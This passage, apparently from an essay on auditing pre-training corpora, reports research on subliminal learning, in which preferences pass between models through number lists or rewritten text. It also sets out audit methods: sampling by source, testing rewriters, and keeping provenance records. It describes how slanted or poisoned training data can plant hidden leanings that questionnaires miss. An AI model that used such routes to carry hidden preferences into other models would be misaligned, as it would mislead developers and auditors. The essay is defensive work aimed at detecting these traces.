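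Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) weaken both reasons in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned small open models on lists of numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. Some preference passed between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and even architectures. It also passed when training changed all the weights of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model.

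The effect was usually far smaller between unrelated models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of the students named the animal with a higher probability than any control student did, and among those the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. But one of these students gained 61 points, so an auditor can't rule out a large effect just because the rewriter and the new model are unrelated. The strongest effects between unrelated models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text.

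Tang and colleagues also tested copies of the model saved at different points in pre-training. Early copies hardly picked up a preference from numbers, and the effect rose sharply in later ones. If rewritten prose behaves the same way, a hidden trace would have most of its effect near the end of pre-training. That is a large assumption, because the evidence comes from number lists and a small model.

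### Sampling by source

An auditor can divide the corpus by website, supplier or rewriter and sample from each part instead of checking every document. Suppose all 10,000 slanted documents in the earlier example came from one site with a million pages. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, an auditor would need a random sample of about 300,000 documents from the whole corpus, but only 300 from that site.

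This approach requires fewer documents only if the auditor knows which sites to check, since taking 300 from each of 1,000 sites of that size also requires 300,000. It makes sense to start with the sites that contribute the most text on sensitive subjects and those the developer plans to use in the final stage.

Ceron and colleagues' results partly support sampling by source, since right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and left-leaning ones from established newspapers. But The Pile, Pythia's corpus, doesn't record which site a document came from. The Chinese corpus gives a stronger reason for caution, because 88% of the matching documents were outside the government and news sites that an auditor would have checked first. Sampling by source works well only until people copy a leaning from the place where it originated to other sites.

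### Testing the rewriter

If a model rewrote some of the text in a corpus, an auditor can test that model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 600 models on up to 200 billion tokens each. All of its synthetic text came from one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so an auditor would have a single rewriter to examine.

Matched rewrites of a few thousand real source pages are enough to detect many leanings. The required sample depends on the size of the shift, not the size of the corpus, so testing a rewriter used on a trillion tokens takes no more work than testing one used on a million. This method would suit leanings such as dropping hedges or softening blunt advice, which affect a measurable share of all rewrites.

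Asking the rewriter about its own preferences is less reliable. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to favour bears, using documents that praised them. Teachers trained with the praise at the start of each document favoured bears about as strongly as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference to their students. Writing the praise in the first person strengthened the teachers' preference and again reduced what their students learned. The students learned from the teachers' next-token probabilities, so the result may not carry over to written text. It still suggests that two rewriters that give identical answers to a questionnaire can have different effects.

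Students also differ in how readily they acquire a preference. Some saved copies of a model were good at passing one on but poor at acquiring one, and others were the reverse. This is another reason not to judge a rewriter safe after testing it on only one student.

Counting words in the rewriter's output might detect some traces. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' number lists with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, the random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Most of what the OLMo students learned therefore depended on how the numbers were arranged.

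### Keeping records of who rewrote what

An auditor can test the model that rewrote a document only if someone recorded which model it was. For each rewritten document, a useful record would identify the source page, the exact version of the model, its full instructions including any system prompt, the filters the text passed, and the stage of training in which it was used. The training mix for Trinity Large, for example, had three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, according to Sirovatka and colleagues. A leaning in the last phase might have a different effect from the same leaning in the first.

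Records of which model wrote each text are easy to keep while the text is being generated and may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. Fine-tuning provides some evidence that they are useful. Goodfire could drop the worst contributors to a fine-tuning dataset because it knew which model had written each response. In a pre-training corpus, the same records would let a developer replace one rewriter's output without having to find the slanted documents in it.

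Records don't cover rewrites that the developer didn't commission, such as the machine-written pages already on the web, and they can also be false. An auditor could check a supplier's record by running the named model with the stated instructions on a sample of the source pages and comparing the results with the delivered text. A large difference would show that something in the record was wrong, but a small one would be less conclusive. The supplier could have added a sentence to the system prompt without recording it, and for faithful paraphrases the change may be too slight to notice in a sample of that size.
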